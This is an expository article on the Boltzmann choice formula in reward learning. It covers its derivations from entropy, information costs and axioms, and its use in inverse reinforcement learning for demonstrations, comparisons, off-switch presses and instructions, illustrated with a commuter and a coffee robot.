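A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so she does best by choosing p = p\*. If the default q is uniform, it cancels and leaves the Boltzmann formula.

Take two options worth 1 and 0, with a uniform default and β = 1.

| Probability of the better option | Average reward | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
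| 50% (default) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 73% (Boltzmann) | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The first improvements in accuracy over the default take very little information, while the last few percentage points take much more. When information is penalized at this rate, always choosing the best option is worse overall than keeping to the default.

#### Habits look like rewards

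The default matters for preference learning because a learner observes only p. Suppose the commuter used to live by the river, so her habitual default is 80% for the riverside road and 10% each for the other two. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, she takes the motorway 41% of the time, the high street 15% and the riverside road 44%. A learner that assumes a uniform default infers that she slightly prefers the riverside road, which is her least favourite.

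More data wouldn't help, because q(c) exp(β r(c)) equals exp(β(r(c) + ln q(c)/β)), so a default has the same effect as an extra reward of ln q(c)/β. The distortion shrinks as β grows, but with a small β it can exceed the real differences in reward. As β approaches zero, she follows her habit instead of choosing at random. Ortega and Braun regard separating the default from the reward as an advance on the quantal response models of game theory, which use the Boltzmann formula with uniform defaults.

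#### One problem, two readings

With a uniform default over n options, the KL divergence equals ln n minus the entropy. The commuter therefore maximises average reward plus 1/β times entropy, which is the modeller's Lagrangian divided by β, apart from constants. Ortega and Braun make the same point in terms of physics. One can read the solution as the most random distribution with a given average reward, a principle of estimation, or as the distribution with the highest average reward for a given amount of information processing, a principle of bounded choice.

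The bounded-choice reading is awkward because a person too limited to find the best road must solve a harder problem that also includes the cost of thinking. Ortega and Braun reply that she needn't solve it. She could draw options at random, keep the best one so far and stop when her time runs out, and an observer could then describe her choices with the formula. In their account, β corresponds to the number of draws.

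The analogy between random search and the Boltzmann rule is loose. If the commuter draws two roads at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the better one, she chooses the motorway 56% of the time, the high street 33% and the riverside road 11%. The odds are 1.67 to 1 between the top two and 3 to 1 between the bottom two. Both reward gaps are 1, so the Boltzmann rule would give the same odds for both pairs, whatever the value of β. Making the motorway ten times as valuable wouldn't change the search probabilities, because this kind of search uses only the ranking. Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between the two rules shrinks exponentially as the number of draws and β grow together. But both rules end up always choosing the best option, so they would have to converge, and the theorem doesn't establish that they make similar mistakes.

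### Choosing what to find out

Matějka and McKay use the economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention to derive the default, which Ortega and Braun take as given. In Matějka and McKay's model, the decision maker starts with only prior beliefs about the rewards. She can learn anything she likes before choosing, but at a cost proportional to the reduction in her uncertainty, measured as entropy. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost with the example of a person who asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, since the expected number of questions is proportional to the reduction in entropy.

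An optimal strategy never produces two different signals that lead to the same action, because the person would be paying for a distinction she doesn't use. One can therefore describe the whole strategy by how often she takes each action in each state of the world. Writing the price of information as 1/β and the true rewards in a given state as v(c), the solution is

P(c) = q(c) exp(β v(c)) / Σ q(c′) exp(β v(c′))

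This is Ortega and Braun's formula, except that q(c) is now the probability that she takes option c, averaged over all states. She chooses q(c) to suit her beliefs and the cost of information, and it usually has no closed form.

Suppose the motorway is worth 1 when clear and 0 when jammed, while the high street is always worth 0.5. The commuter can check the traffic, but each unit of information subtracts 1 from the value of the trip, so β = 1.

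| Chance that the motorway is clear | Takes motorway on average | When it is clear | When it is jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 60% | 91% | 94% | 86% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row the motorway is such a good bet that she doesn't check. In the middle row she checks a little, and still drives into the jam 86% of the time. A learner whose data showed the jam, and which assumed she knew about it, would infer that she likes traffic jams. The plain Boltzmann model can't produce wrong choices more than half the time unless β is negative. Rational inattention can do so with a positive β, because the error comes from her beliefs rather than her preferences.

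Matějka and McKay recover the plain formula when the options are interchangeable in the person's beliefs before she investigates them. They consider this assumption a plausible benchmark. It may hold for a labeller who sees two unlabelled chatbot answers, but it is unlikely to hold for a commuter who has driven home many times.

When the options are not interchangeable, the model differs from Luce's model and from random utility models. If the person knows in advance that two options are duplicates, adding the second one doesn't change the probability of choosing any third option. Adding an option can even make an existing option more popular, which no random utility model allows. Suppose the commuter always takes the high street because checking the motorway isn't worth the trouble. Then a toll road opens that is very good in some conditions and very bad in others. Checking is now worthwhile,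 and some evenings she takes the motorway because of what she learns.

The model also brings back zero probabilities, because an option that is worse than another in every state gets q(c) = 0 and is never chosen. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) restores a positive probability by making the options costly to identify. Choices then favour characteristics that are common among the available options, so a person can end up with an inferior outcome without deliberately choosing it. This version needs one more parameter than the original model.

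All these results depend on measuring information by entropy, as Matějka and McKay acknowledge. The total cost needn't be proportional to the amount of information, though. If it rises faster than the amount does, 1/β is the cost of the last unit of information the person acquires. β then changes with the stakes, so a learner can't assume that a β estimated from one decision applies to another.

### Effort and other costs

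A person may know which option is best and still make a mistake when carrying out the choice. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) models a person who has to make an effort to avoid such mistakes, and whose payoff is the value of the outcome minus the disutility of that effort. The paper gives axioms for a particular disutility function, from which the Boltzmann formula follows as a special case. This account fits the commuter's missed junction better than rational inattention does, because she knew which road she wanted.

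Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, ask what happens with other costs. Their person picks probabilities to maximise

Σ [p(c) r(c) − k(p(c))]

where k can be any smooth, strictly convex function that is steep enough near zero to keep every option in play. At the maximum, r(c) − k′(p(c)) is the same for every option, since otherwise she could gain by shifting probability from one to another. If k(p) = (1/β) p ln p, then k′(p) = (ln p + 1)/β, so ln p(c) equals β r(c) plus a constant. This is the Boltzmann formula again.

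Other cost functions give different choice rules. For example, suppose k(p) = −ln p, one option is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. With a single rival, the odds in favour of the best option are 1.62 to 1. With ten rivals, its odds against any one of them fall to 1.10 to 1, so the person discriminates less between options when there are more of them. Under the Boltzmann formula, these odds would not change with the number of rivals.

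Fudenberg and colleagues characterise the whole family by a weaker version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Some increasing function must rescale the choice probabilities so that their ratios do not depend on the other options available. Luce's condition is the case where no rescaling is needed, and only the entropy cost satisfies it. The entropy assumption can therefore be tested with choices from sets of different sizes.

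The same objective also describes people who randomise on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues show that it fits someone who is unsure of her own tastes and hedges, as if an opponent would reduce the value of whatever she favoured most. They cite lottery experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which a large majority of subjects gave different answers to the same question asked several times in a row, even though they knew it would be repeated. Subjects typically explained that they didn't know which option was best and didn't want to commit to one. About 29% chose to flip a coin even though the flip cost them money.

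If a labeller's answers vary for this reason, the minority answers are not mistakes, and a learner that corrects them overrides something the labeller wanted. We can't tell from the choice probabilities whether this is the reason, because an entropy cost and Gumbel noise in the labeller's valuations predict the same probabilities.

### Pitis's theorem

The derivations so far assume an objective and then maximise it. Pitis instead derives the formula from axioms, along with the *entropy bonus*, the extra 1/β times entropy that soft Q-values include. The bonus conflicts with standard expected utility theory, in which a random mixture of outcomes is worth exactly the average of its parts.

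His solution is to separate chance from choice. The standard axioms apply to randomness that the environment imposes on someone following a fixed plan. Where the agent selects an action, there are two further axioms, each with one part about probabilities and one about value:

- *Policy IIA*: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values.
- *Value IIA*: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed from the choice set.
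- *Policy monotonicity*: better actions are more likely.
- *Value monotonicity*: improving an action never lowers the value of the choice set.

With at least three actions, these axioms hold if and only if the agent follows the Boltzmann formula for some positive β and values a choice set at (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(c)). This value equals the average Q-value plus the entropy bonus. Policy IIA and policy monotonicity alone imply the Boltzmann formula, by the same Cauchy argument that turned Luce's weights into exponentials, so the theorem's new result is the entropy bonus.

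Value IIA rules out valuing a choice at its average reward. Suppose the commuter has two equally good roads and takes each half the time. Closing one leaves her average reward unchanged. With three equally good roads, she takes each a third of the time, and closing one still leaves the average unchanged. The loss is zero in both cases but the probabilities differ, which Value IIA does not allow.

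To find the value that works, Pitis builds a choice set one action at a time and requires the set's total value to be the same in any order. The loss from removing an action with probability p must then be −(1/β) ln(1 − p). At β = 1, the commuter would lose 1.09 if the motorway closed and 0.09 if the riverside road did.

Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption and shows that, given the other axioms, either of two alternatives could replace it. The first is that a small improvement to an action raises the value of the choice set in proportion to the action's probability. The second is an additive cost like that of Fudenberg and colleagues. Both link the value of a choice set to the choice probabilities, which don't determine that value on their own.

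The commuter's three roads at β = 1 show how much it leaves open.

| How she values having all three roads | Value | Effect of closing all but the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward plus entropy bonus | 2.41 | Loses 0.41 |
| Average reward only | 1.58 | Gains 0.42 |
| Average reward minus information cost, uniform default | 1.31 | Gains 0.69 |

How often she takes each road is the same in all three rows, but the rows differ in whether bad roads benefit her. A learner that uses soft Q-values assumes the top row at every later decision, so it assumes she wants to reach places where she has many options. The learner can't determine whether that is true by observing a single choice among the roads.

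Pitis acknowledges that the theorem assumes that being able to choose is valuable and doesn't explain why. The axioms don't determine β, and the usual reasons for acting randomly, such as exploration or robustness, don't determine the formula, the bonus or β. In his words, the theorem replaces the question "why softmax and the entropy bonus?" with "why Policy and Value IIA?" He intends the axioms as a guide to how an artificial agent should choose, not as a description of people.

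### How far the derivations support the model

The maximum-entropy argument justifies a modeller's guess, not a psychological theory. It is a good argument when the modeller knows only the average reward. But researchers often know more, for instance that people stick to habits or overlook options. Under the same principle, they must then add those facts as constraints, which generally leads to a different formula.

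The cost arguments do make a claim about people, but they derive the formula from a particular cost without showing that anyone faces it. Under Ortega and Braun's axioms, cost depends only on probabilities, so telling apart two nearly identical roads costs the same as telling apart two very different ones. That seems implausible, because similar options, such as two phone contracts, can be harder to tell apart. One could test the account by making thinking harder, for example with a time limit, and checking whether choices move towards the person's default as the formula predicts. A good fit to choices made under one set of conditions wouldn't distinguish a cost of thinking from random noise.

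Pitis lists six earlier derivations, from choice theory to rational inattention, and regards their convergence as evidence that the Boltzmann form is structurally important. It would be stronger evidence if the derivations were independent. He identifies IIA as the shared assumption in three of them. The others use entropy or a close relative, which is closely related to IIA, since Fudenberg and colleagues show that IIA selects the entropy cost from all the additive ones. The algebra is similar too, because requiring Luce's odds to multiply along a chain of options is the same, after taking logarithms, as requiring Ortega and Braun's costs to add up along a chain of steps.

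Because of this overlap, evidence that people violate IIA casts doubt on most of the derivations at once. Rational inattention is a partial exception, because it departs from the plain formula whenever the person's beliefs favour some options over others.

Reward-learning researchers have used these results to support the model. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Ortega and Braun's work and conclude that the Boltzmann model has "a certain theoretical justification". They correctly state that the person must start out indifferent between her actions. But this condition fails in an example they give, in which someone crossing a city chooses between walking and a taxi and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. Her default probability for the bicycle is zero, and it stays zero however large the reward. A learner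 that assumes she started out indifferent would take her choice as evidence that she dislikes cycling.

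## Applying the formula to actions, trajectories, comparisons and other feedback

The derivations so far concern one choice from a known list. A drive home contains dozens of choices, and researchers have modeled such a sequence both as a single choice among whole routes and as a separate choice at every junction. With the same rewards and β, the two models can give the same drive very different probabilities. The formulas below omit discounting.

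### Scoring each action by its Q-value

Ramachandran and Amir score a demonstration one action at a time. In state s, the probability of action a is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The probability of the whole demonstration is the product of these terms over its steps. The model supposes that the person is trying to collect reward, not exploring, and that she behaves the same way each time she returns to a state.

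The modelled commuter may make a mistake at any junction, but she chooses each turn as if she will make no mistakes later, because Q-values assume optimal behaviour after the current action.

To infer rewards, Ramachandran and Amir use a sampler called PolicyWalk, which moves among candidate reward functions and spends more time at the probable ones:

1. Pick a random reward for every state from a grid of values, and compute the optimal policy, meaning the best action in each state.
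2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid.
3. Compute the old policy's Q-values under the new rewards. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Accept the proposal with probability equal to the new candidate's posterior probability divided by the old one's, or always if that ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise stay put.
5. Return to step 2, and at the end average the rewards visited.

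Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the average reward function has the lowest expected loss, given the learner's remaining uncertainty about the reward.

The proof that the sampler converges quickly under a uniform prior uses only the formula's numerator. The denominator, a sum over actions, also changes with the candidate reward, so a sampler has to keep it. Otherwise, a reward function that raises the value of every action would seem to explain any behaviour better.

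In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that assumed perfect choice. The demonstrators were simulated agents, one that hadn't finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither was Boltzmann-rational, so the result is some evidence that the model tolerates other kinds of mistake. The method was harder to scale. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reduces the computation needed for each step by sampling values and calculating rewards from them, and extends this kind of sampling to continuous spaces.

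### Scoring the whole trajectory

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached the Boltzmann formula from a different problem. They assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that if a learner's average feature totals match the demonstrator's, the learner earns the same reward as she does, whatever the weights are. But many mixtures of routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues pick the mixture with the highest entropy, which is

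P(ξ) = exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Σ exp(θ · f(ξ′))

Here ξ is a trajectory, f(ξ) lists its feature totals, θ lists their weights, and the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′.

The derivation is the maximum-entropy one from the previous section, except that the modeller knows only the features. The Lagrange multipliers are therefore the reward weights, already multiplied by β.

The commuter took the motorway on nine of ten evenings and the river road on the other. Suppose the only feature is time saved, which is 2 for the motorway, 1 for the high street and 0 for the river road. Her average is 1.8. At θ = 1 the model's average is only 1.575, so the learner raises θ until the averages match, at about 1.72. The fitted model then gives the motorway 83%, the high street 15% and the river road 3%, although she never took the high street and took the river road 10% of the time. The model matches her average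 time saved but not how often she took each route, and the learner would need another feature, such as scenery, to do better.

A city has far too many routes to list, so the algorithm works through the road network instead:

1. Start with a guess at θ.
2. Work backwards from the destination, computing for each state the total exponentiated reward of all the paths that lead on from it. (With chance, average over the possible next states.)
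3. Set each action's probability to its share of its state's total.
4. Work forwards from the start with those probabilities to find how often the model visits each state, and so its average features.
5. Raise the weight of every feature that the demonstrator has more of than the model, lower the others, and repeat until the averages match.

#### Where the two scores part

Suppose that action A leads to one path worth 1, and action B leads to ten paths worth 0.9 each. At β = 1, scoring the actions by their Q-values gives A a probability of 52%, because the best path after A is worth 0.1 more than the best path after B. Scoring trajectories gives A only 10%, because each of B's ten paths has nearly as much weight as A's single path. Under trajectory scoring, A is the more likely action only when β is above 23.

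Ziebart and colleagues consider the Q-value model faulty. In their example, three equally good paths connect two places, and two of the paths share their first stretch. Q-values give the separate path a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and these probabilities can change for the return trip. Trajectory scoring gives each path a probability of one third in both directions. It also guarantees that a better path is never less likely than a worse one, which Q-values don't.

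I think neither answer is right in general. A driver who picks from a mental list of routes may well choose the B side more often because it has more routes. But if the ten paths are the same road with trivial lane changes, the trajectory score depends on how finely someone divided that road into paths.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403.

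| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | n/a |
| Q-values | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Whole trajectory | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The trajectory model predicts the route only slightly better, but its advantage in log probability is larger and makes a typical trip nearly three times as likely. Some of that advantage may come from fitting the model within a class of reasonably good paths, since leaving out bad paths raises the probability of all the rest. The road network in this test was also deterministic, so a driver who turned left always ended up on the left-hand road.

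### Why trajectory scoring misreads chance

Suppose a person can choose a safe reward of 1 or a coin flip that pays +4 or −4. The flip has an expected value of 0, so at β = 1 a Boltzmann model that scores actions by their Q-values gives it a probability of 27%. A model that scores trajectories multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance outcomes along it. The safe path has weight e, or about 2.7, and the flip has weight ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴, or about 27.3, nearly all of it from the winning path. This model therefore gives the flip a probability of 91%.

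Ziebart and colleagues introduced this version as an approximation for cases where randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Their exact formula gives 48%, which is also wrong, because it calculates what she would choose if she knew how the coin would land, then averages over the two results.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same scoring by inferring what a person probably did, given that things went well. This condition makes the bet look likely, because most people who end up with +4 took it. It also changes the coin's odds, so that heads comes up in 99.97% of the weighted flips. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artifact of exact inference.

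The error distorts what a learner infers. Suppose a person takes the bet 27% of the time, and the learner knows the safe option is worth 1 and a loss −4 but has to infer what a win is worth. Under trajectory scoring, it infers that a win is worth 0.68 instead of 4, mistaking her caution for a low value placed on winning.

Ghosal and colleagues explain why in a footnote. When outcomes are random, a person can choose her actions but can't choose a trajectory in advance.

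### Soft Q-values and causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed the model by changing which entropy it maximises. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a trajectory into a part from the person's choices and a part from the environment. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. *Causal entropy* includes only the part from her choices, each conditioned on what she knew when she made it.

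Maximising causal entropy, again with matched feature averages, gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

The expectation E averages over the states s′ that might come next, and the sum runs over the actions available in s. The person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q_soft(s, a)). Replacing V_soft with the maximum of Q_soft over actions would turn Q_soft into the ordinary Q-value.

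The algorithm closely resembles the 2008 one:

1. At the last step, set each action's soft Q-value to its immediate reward.
2. Compute V_soft for every state.
3. Go back one step, and add to each action's reward the average V_soft of the states it may lead to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start, and convert the soft Q-values into action probabilities.
5. Run forwards to get the model's average features, and adjust the weights as before.

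The 2008 backward pass amounts to adding (1/β) ln E[exp(β V(s′))], which averages over chance after exponentiating the values, so one very good outcome can outweigh the rest. The soft Bellman equation averages the values themselves. Ziebart and colleagues describe the older rule as letting the agent ignore the true odds in exchange for a penalty, the logarithm of an outcome's probability. In the coin flip, the rule treats an even chance of +4 as a certainty and subtracts a penalty of 0.69, so the bet counts as worth 3.31.

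When transitions are deterministic, soft Q-values and trajectory scoring give each trajectory the same probability. Under soft Q-values, each action has probability exp(β(r(s, a) + V_soft(s′) − V_soft(s))). When these probabilities are multiplied along a trajectory, every V_soft cancels except the first and the last. The last is zero because no reward follows it, so the product is exp(β × total reward) divided by a constant that depends only on the starting state.

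| Choice at β = 1 | Q-values | Whole trajectory | Soft Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one path worth 1) over B (ten worth 0.9) | 52% | 10% | 10% |
| Coin flip (+4 or −4) over a safe 1 | 27% | 91% | 27% |

Soft Q-values fix the coin flip, but the commuter still prefers actions that lead to many paths. She also can't plan around her own mistakes. Because of the entropy bonus, a junction's soft value is never below that of its best road, so she never avoids a junction on the grounds that she might take a worse road there.

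Ziebart and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated chase in which three agents moved around a small grid and their moves sometimes failed. Causal entropy consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the trajectory rule did. The agents planned optimally over randomly chosen horizons, so neither model described them exactly. The result is decent evidence about handling chance, but it doesn't test how well either model predicts human choices. Causal entropy is still in use, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents.

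Economists derived the same equations from random utility. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person at each step picks the action with the highest sum of immediate utility, expected future utility and Gumbel noise, which is drawn afresh for every action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats this model and the Boltzmann model as one.

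A close fit to the actions is weak evidence for this model, because the model can fit nearly any behaviour. If every action has a nonzero probability, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability makes every soft value zero at β = 1, and the model reproduces the behaviour perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this solution and shows that it ranks policies correctly as long as the environment stays the same and the model holds. Predicting what the commuter would do after the council moves a junction requires further assumptions about the reward, such as fixing one action's reward at zero.

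### Comparing two trajectories

If a person watches two trajectories and picks the better one, the formula is

P(ξ₁ over ξ₂) = exp(β r(ξ₁)) / (exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with total reward as the value. Reward model training for chatbots uses the same form, with answers in place of trajectories. Because the person isn't planning anything, the learner doesn't need a theory of how people plan.

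Total reward is the right score here even when luck played a part, because the outcome is already settled. At β = 1, she prefers a recording of a won bet to a safe reward of 1 with probability 95%, and a recording of a lost bet with probability 0.7%. This assumes she judges what happened. If she marks down a reckless bet that paid off, the formula will count her disapproval of the decision as dislike of the result.

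A comparison is informative only about the person's preferences over what differs between the two trajectories. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If both paths reach the goal but only one crosses the rug, the person's answer is informative about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration of the better path is informative about both, because she could have shown a path that never reached the goal.

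### Turning other behaviour into choices

Pressing an off switch has no reward of its own, because the reward function scores only trajectories. Jeon and colleagues bridge the gap with a *grounding function*, written ψ, which assigns to each thing a person could do a trajectory, or a probability distribution over trajectories. The probability of the person choosing c is then

P(c) = exp(β E[r(ξ)]) / Σ exp(β E[r(ξ′)])

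where ξ is drawn from ψ(c), and ξ′ from ψ(c′) for each option c′ in the choice set. To use a new kind of feedback, a designer has to say what else the person could have done and what each option means for the robot.

#### Switching the robot off

A robot carrying coffee plans to take three steps over bare floor, two over a rug and one to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2. Each step on the rug gives a reward of −3 if the owner minds the rug and 0 if she doesn't, and the learner doesn't know which is true. The owner switches the robot off after the third step.

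Her choice set contains two options, pressing the button and doing nothing. Doing nothing grounds to the full path. Pressing the button grounds to the steps taken so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time.

| | She minds the rug | She doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the full path | −4 | 2 |
| Reward of stopping after step 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of pressing at β = 1 | 98% | 12% |

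Starting from even odds, her press raises the odds that she minds to 8.2 to 1. If she had done nothing, the odds that she doesn't mind would have been 49 to 1. Doing nothing is therefore the stronger evidence, but she would also have done nothing if she had been in another room.

The grounding can also reverse the inference. If she presses the button one step later, when the robot is already on the rug, the grounding treats stopping as standing on the rug for the last three steps. That carries a penalty of 9 if she minds the rug, compared with only 4 for carrying on, so the learner infers, at odds of 18 to 1, that she doesn't mind it. Ghosal and colleagues instead end the episode at the stop and let her choose any stopping point along a plan she can see in full. This reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, but they still favor the wrong conclusion because she could have stopped the robot a step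 earlier. Neither version describes a person who only noticed the problem when the wheels touched the rug.

#### Giving an instruction

Jeon and colleagues ground an instruction as a uniform distribution over all the trajectories consistent with it. Suppose a robot can cross a rug to reach its goal, go around the rug, or stay put, and its owner tells it to avoid the rug. Going around and staying put both comply, so the instruction, taken literally, gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

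The choice set supplies a reason. Suppose she could also have said "go to the goal" or "stay there", and the learner considers two candidate rewards. If she wants her coffee and hates footprints, crossing is worth −2, going round is worth 2 and staying is worth 0. If she wants the robot to keep still, crossing and going round are each worth −2 and staying is worth 0.

| Instruction | Value if she wants coffee | Value if she wants stillness |
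|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the rug" | 1 | −1 |
| "Go to the goal" | 0 | −2 |
| "Stay there" | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "avoid the rug" at β = 1 | 58% | 24% |

The instruction favours coffee by 2.4 to 1, because someone who wanted stillness would more likely have asked for it. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their formula matches a standard model of it. But the inference is sensitive to which other instructions we assume she could have given. If "go round the rug to the goal" is added to them, both probabilities become 22%, and the original instruction no longer gives any information about which she wants.

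#### The other kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What her choice grounds to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
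| Improvement | The robot's path and her edited version | The trajectory itself |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function a designer might have written | How the robot behaves in training under that function |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, punishment | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what she had expected it to do |
| State of the room | Every state the room could have been in | An even mixture of past human behaviour that ends in that state |
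| Credit assignment | Every stretch of a set length within a trajectory | That stretch |

In the proxy reward row, a hand-written reward function is evidence about what the designer wants, but it is reliable only in the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. The praise row is based on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot relative to their expectations. If the robot does exactly what the person expected, the formula gives praise a probability of 50%, however good the behaviour was. The learner also needs the person's expectations, which it usually can't observe.

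Some methods have to be altered to fit the formula. The original method for learning from the state of a room added up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced it. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those histories inside the exponential, and acknowledge that the two versions generally differ. They expect the framework to cover many types of feedback, but not all.

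### Combining several kinds of evidence

The learner multiplies the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback, just as it did for the commuter's ten evenings and under the same independence assumption:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P₁(c₁ | r) × … × Pₙ(cₙ | r)

Each factor is a Boltzmann formula with its own choice set, grounding and coefficient βᵢ. Separate coefficients are useful because steering a robot arm may be much harder than picking the better of two videos.

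When two pieces of evidence conflict, the coefficients determine which one prevails. In the coffee robot example, the first press of the button made it 8.2 to 1 that the owner minds the rug. Suppose she later compares two recordings and picks the path straight over the rug, worth −4 if she minds and 2 if she doesn't, over a detour worth 1 either way. With a coefficient of 1, that answer is 109 to 1 evidence that she doesn't mind, and the combined odds are 13 to 1 that she doesn't. With a coefficient of 0.5 for comparisons, the same answer is only 8.2 to 1 evidence and almost cancels the press.

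A learner can also use the formula to request whichever type of feedback should narrow down the reward most. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning the reward estimate. Ghosal and colleagues found that the ranking depends on the coefficient, and that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people choose very noisily.

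Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong result when the pieces of feedback aren't independent. If the owner switches the robot off and then pushes it away from the rug, both because of the same misunderstanding, the learner counts one mistake twice. Her decision to use the button is also evidence, since she could have pushed the robot or spoken to it instead. Jeon and colleagues call this decision a meta-choice and model it with a separate Boltzmann formula, which has its own coefficient and a choice set of the kinds of feedback she could have given.

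## The set of options and the normalising sum

Suppose roadworks have closed the motorway, and the commuter drives home by the high street rather than the riverside road. A learner's conclusion from this depends on which roads it treats as available to her. As before, the motorway, high street and riverside road are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her under "speed", and 0, 1 and 2 under "scenery". The table uses β = 1.

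| Roads the learner thinks were open | Probability of the high street under "speed" | Under "scenery" | What her choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High street and riverside (correct) | 0.73 | 0.27 | Speed, by 2.7 to 1 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.24 | Nothing |
| Motorway and high street | 0.27 | 0.73 | Scenery, by 2.7 to 1 |

She made the same choice in every row. That choice is evidence of her preferences only relative to the roads she rejected, so a learner with the wrong list of roads can learn nothing from it or infer the opposite of what she prefers.

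The choice set affects the result only through the normalising sum. The weight of the high street, exp(1), is 2.72 throughout. With the correct set, the sum is 3.72 under "speed" and 10.11 under "scenery", because someone who liked scenery would have turned down a much better option. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) treats the sum as a rough measure of the reward available across all trajectories. A demonstration supports a goal if it collects more reward than that measure.

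### Visible and invisible choice sets

The choice set is explicit when a labeller picks one of two clips, but implicit when a commuter drives a route, because nobody has listed every route she could have driven.

Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off between asking a person to compare two clips and observing which route she chooses. Her answer about two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among a thousand routes can carry almost ten. Showing her a thousand clips would be impractical, but she can search a large set of routes in her head. The learner then needs an assumption about which routes were in that set, and has to compute a sum over them.

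### Computing the sum

The sum can have an enormous number of terms. A robot that can move in eight directions on a grid for 35 steps has about 4 × 10³¹ possible sequences of moves. The learner also has to recompute the sum whenever it changes its estimate of the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the feature-matching rule from the previous section as a way of making the demonstrations as probable as possible. That rule doesn't avoid the problem, because the model's expected totals are averages over the same set of trajectories.

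In small problems, dynamic programming can compute the normalising sum exactly. All the paths through a given square share the same continuations, so the backward pass from the previous section needs only one term for each combination of square, move and time step. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, that is 112,000 terms.

This works only when there are few enough states to list. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) points out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints, each with ten possible angles and ten possible speeds, has 10¹⁴ states. The learner also needs a model of how each action changes the state, which is often unavailable when a robot handles unfamiliar objects.

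#### A bell curve around the demonstration

Levine and Koltun avoid the full sum with a Laplace approximation. They replace the total reward, as a function of the person's actions, with a quadratic that matches it near the demonstration. The exponential of such a quadratic is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has a simple formula. For a single continuous action with β = 1, if the reward has slope g and curvature −h at the demonstrated action, the probability density of that action is approximately

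√(h/2π) × exp(−g²/(2h))

A candidate reward therefore scores well if the demonstration is close to a peak (small g) and the peak is sharp (large h). With many actions, g becomes a vector and h a matrix. Computing time then grows with the cube of the path's length, but treating the dynamics as linear near the demonstration makes it proportional to the length.

The approximation in effect replaces the choice set with small variations on what the person did. Levine and Koltun see this as an advantage, since a skilled driver might take every turn perfectly while following a poor route. Their method can learn from her cornering without inferring that she likes the route, but it also can't learn much from her choice of route when that choice was deliberate.

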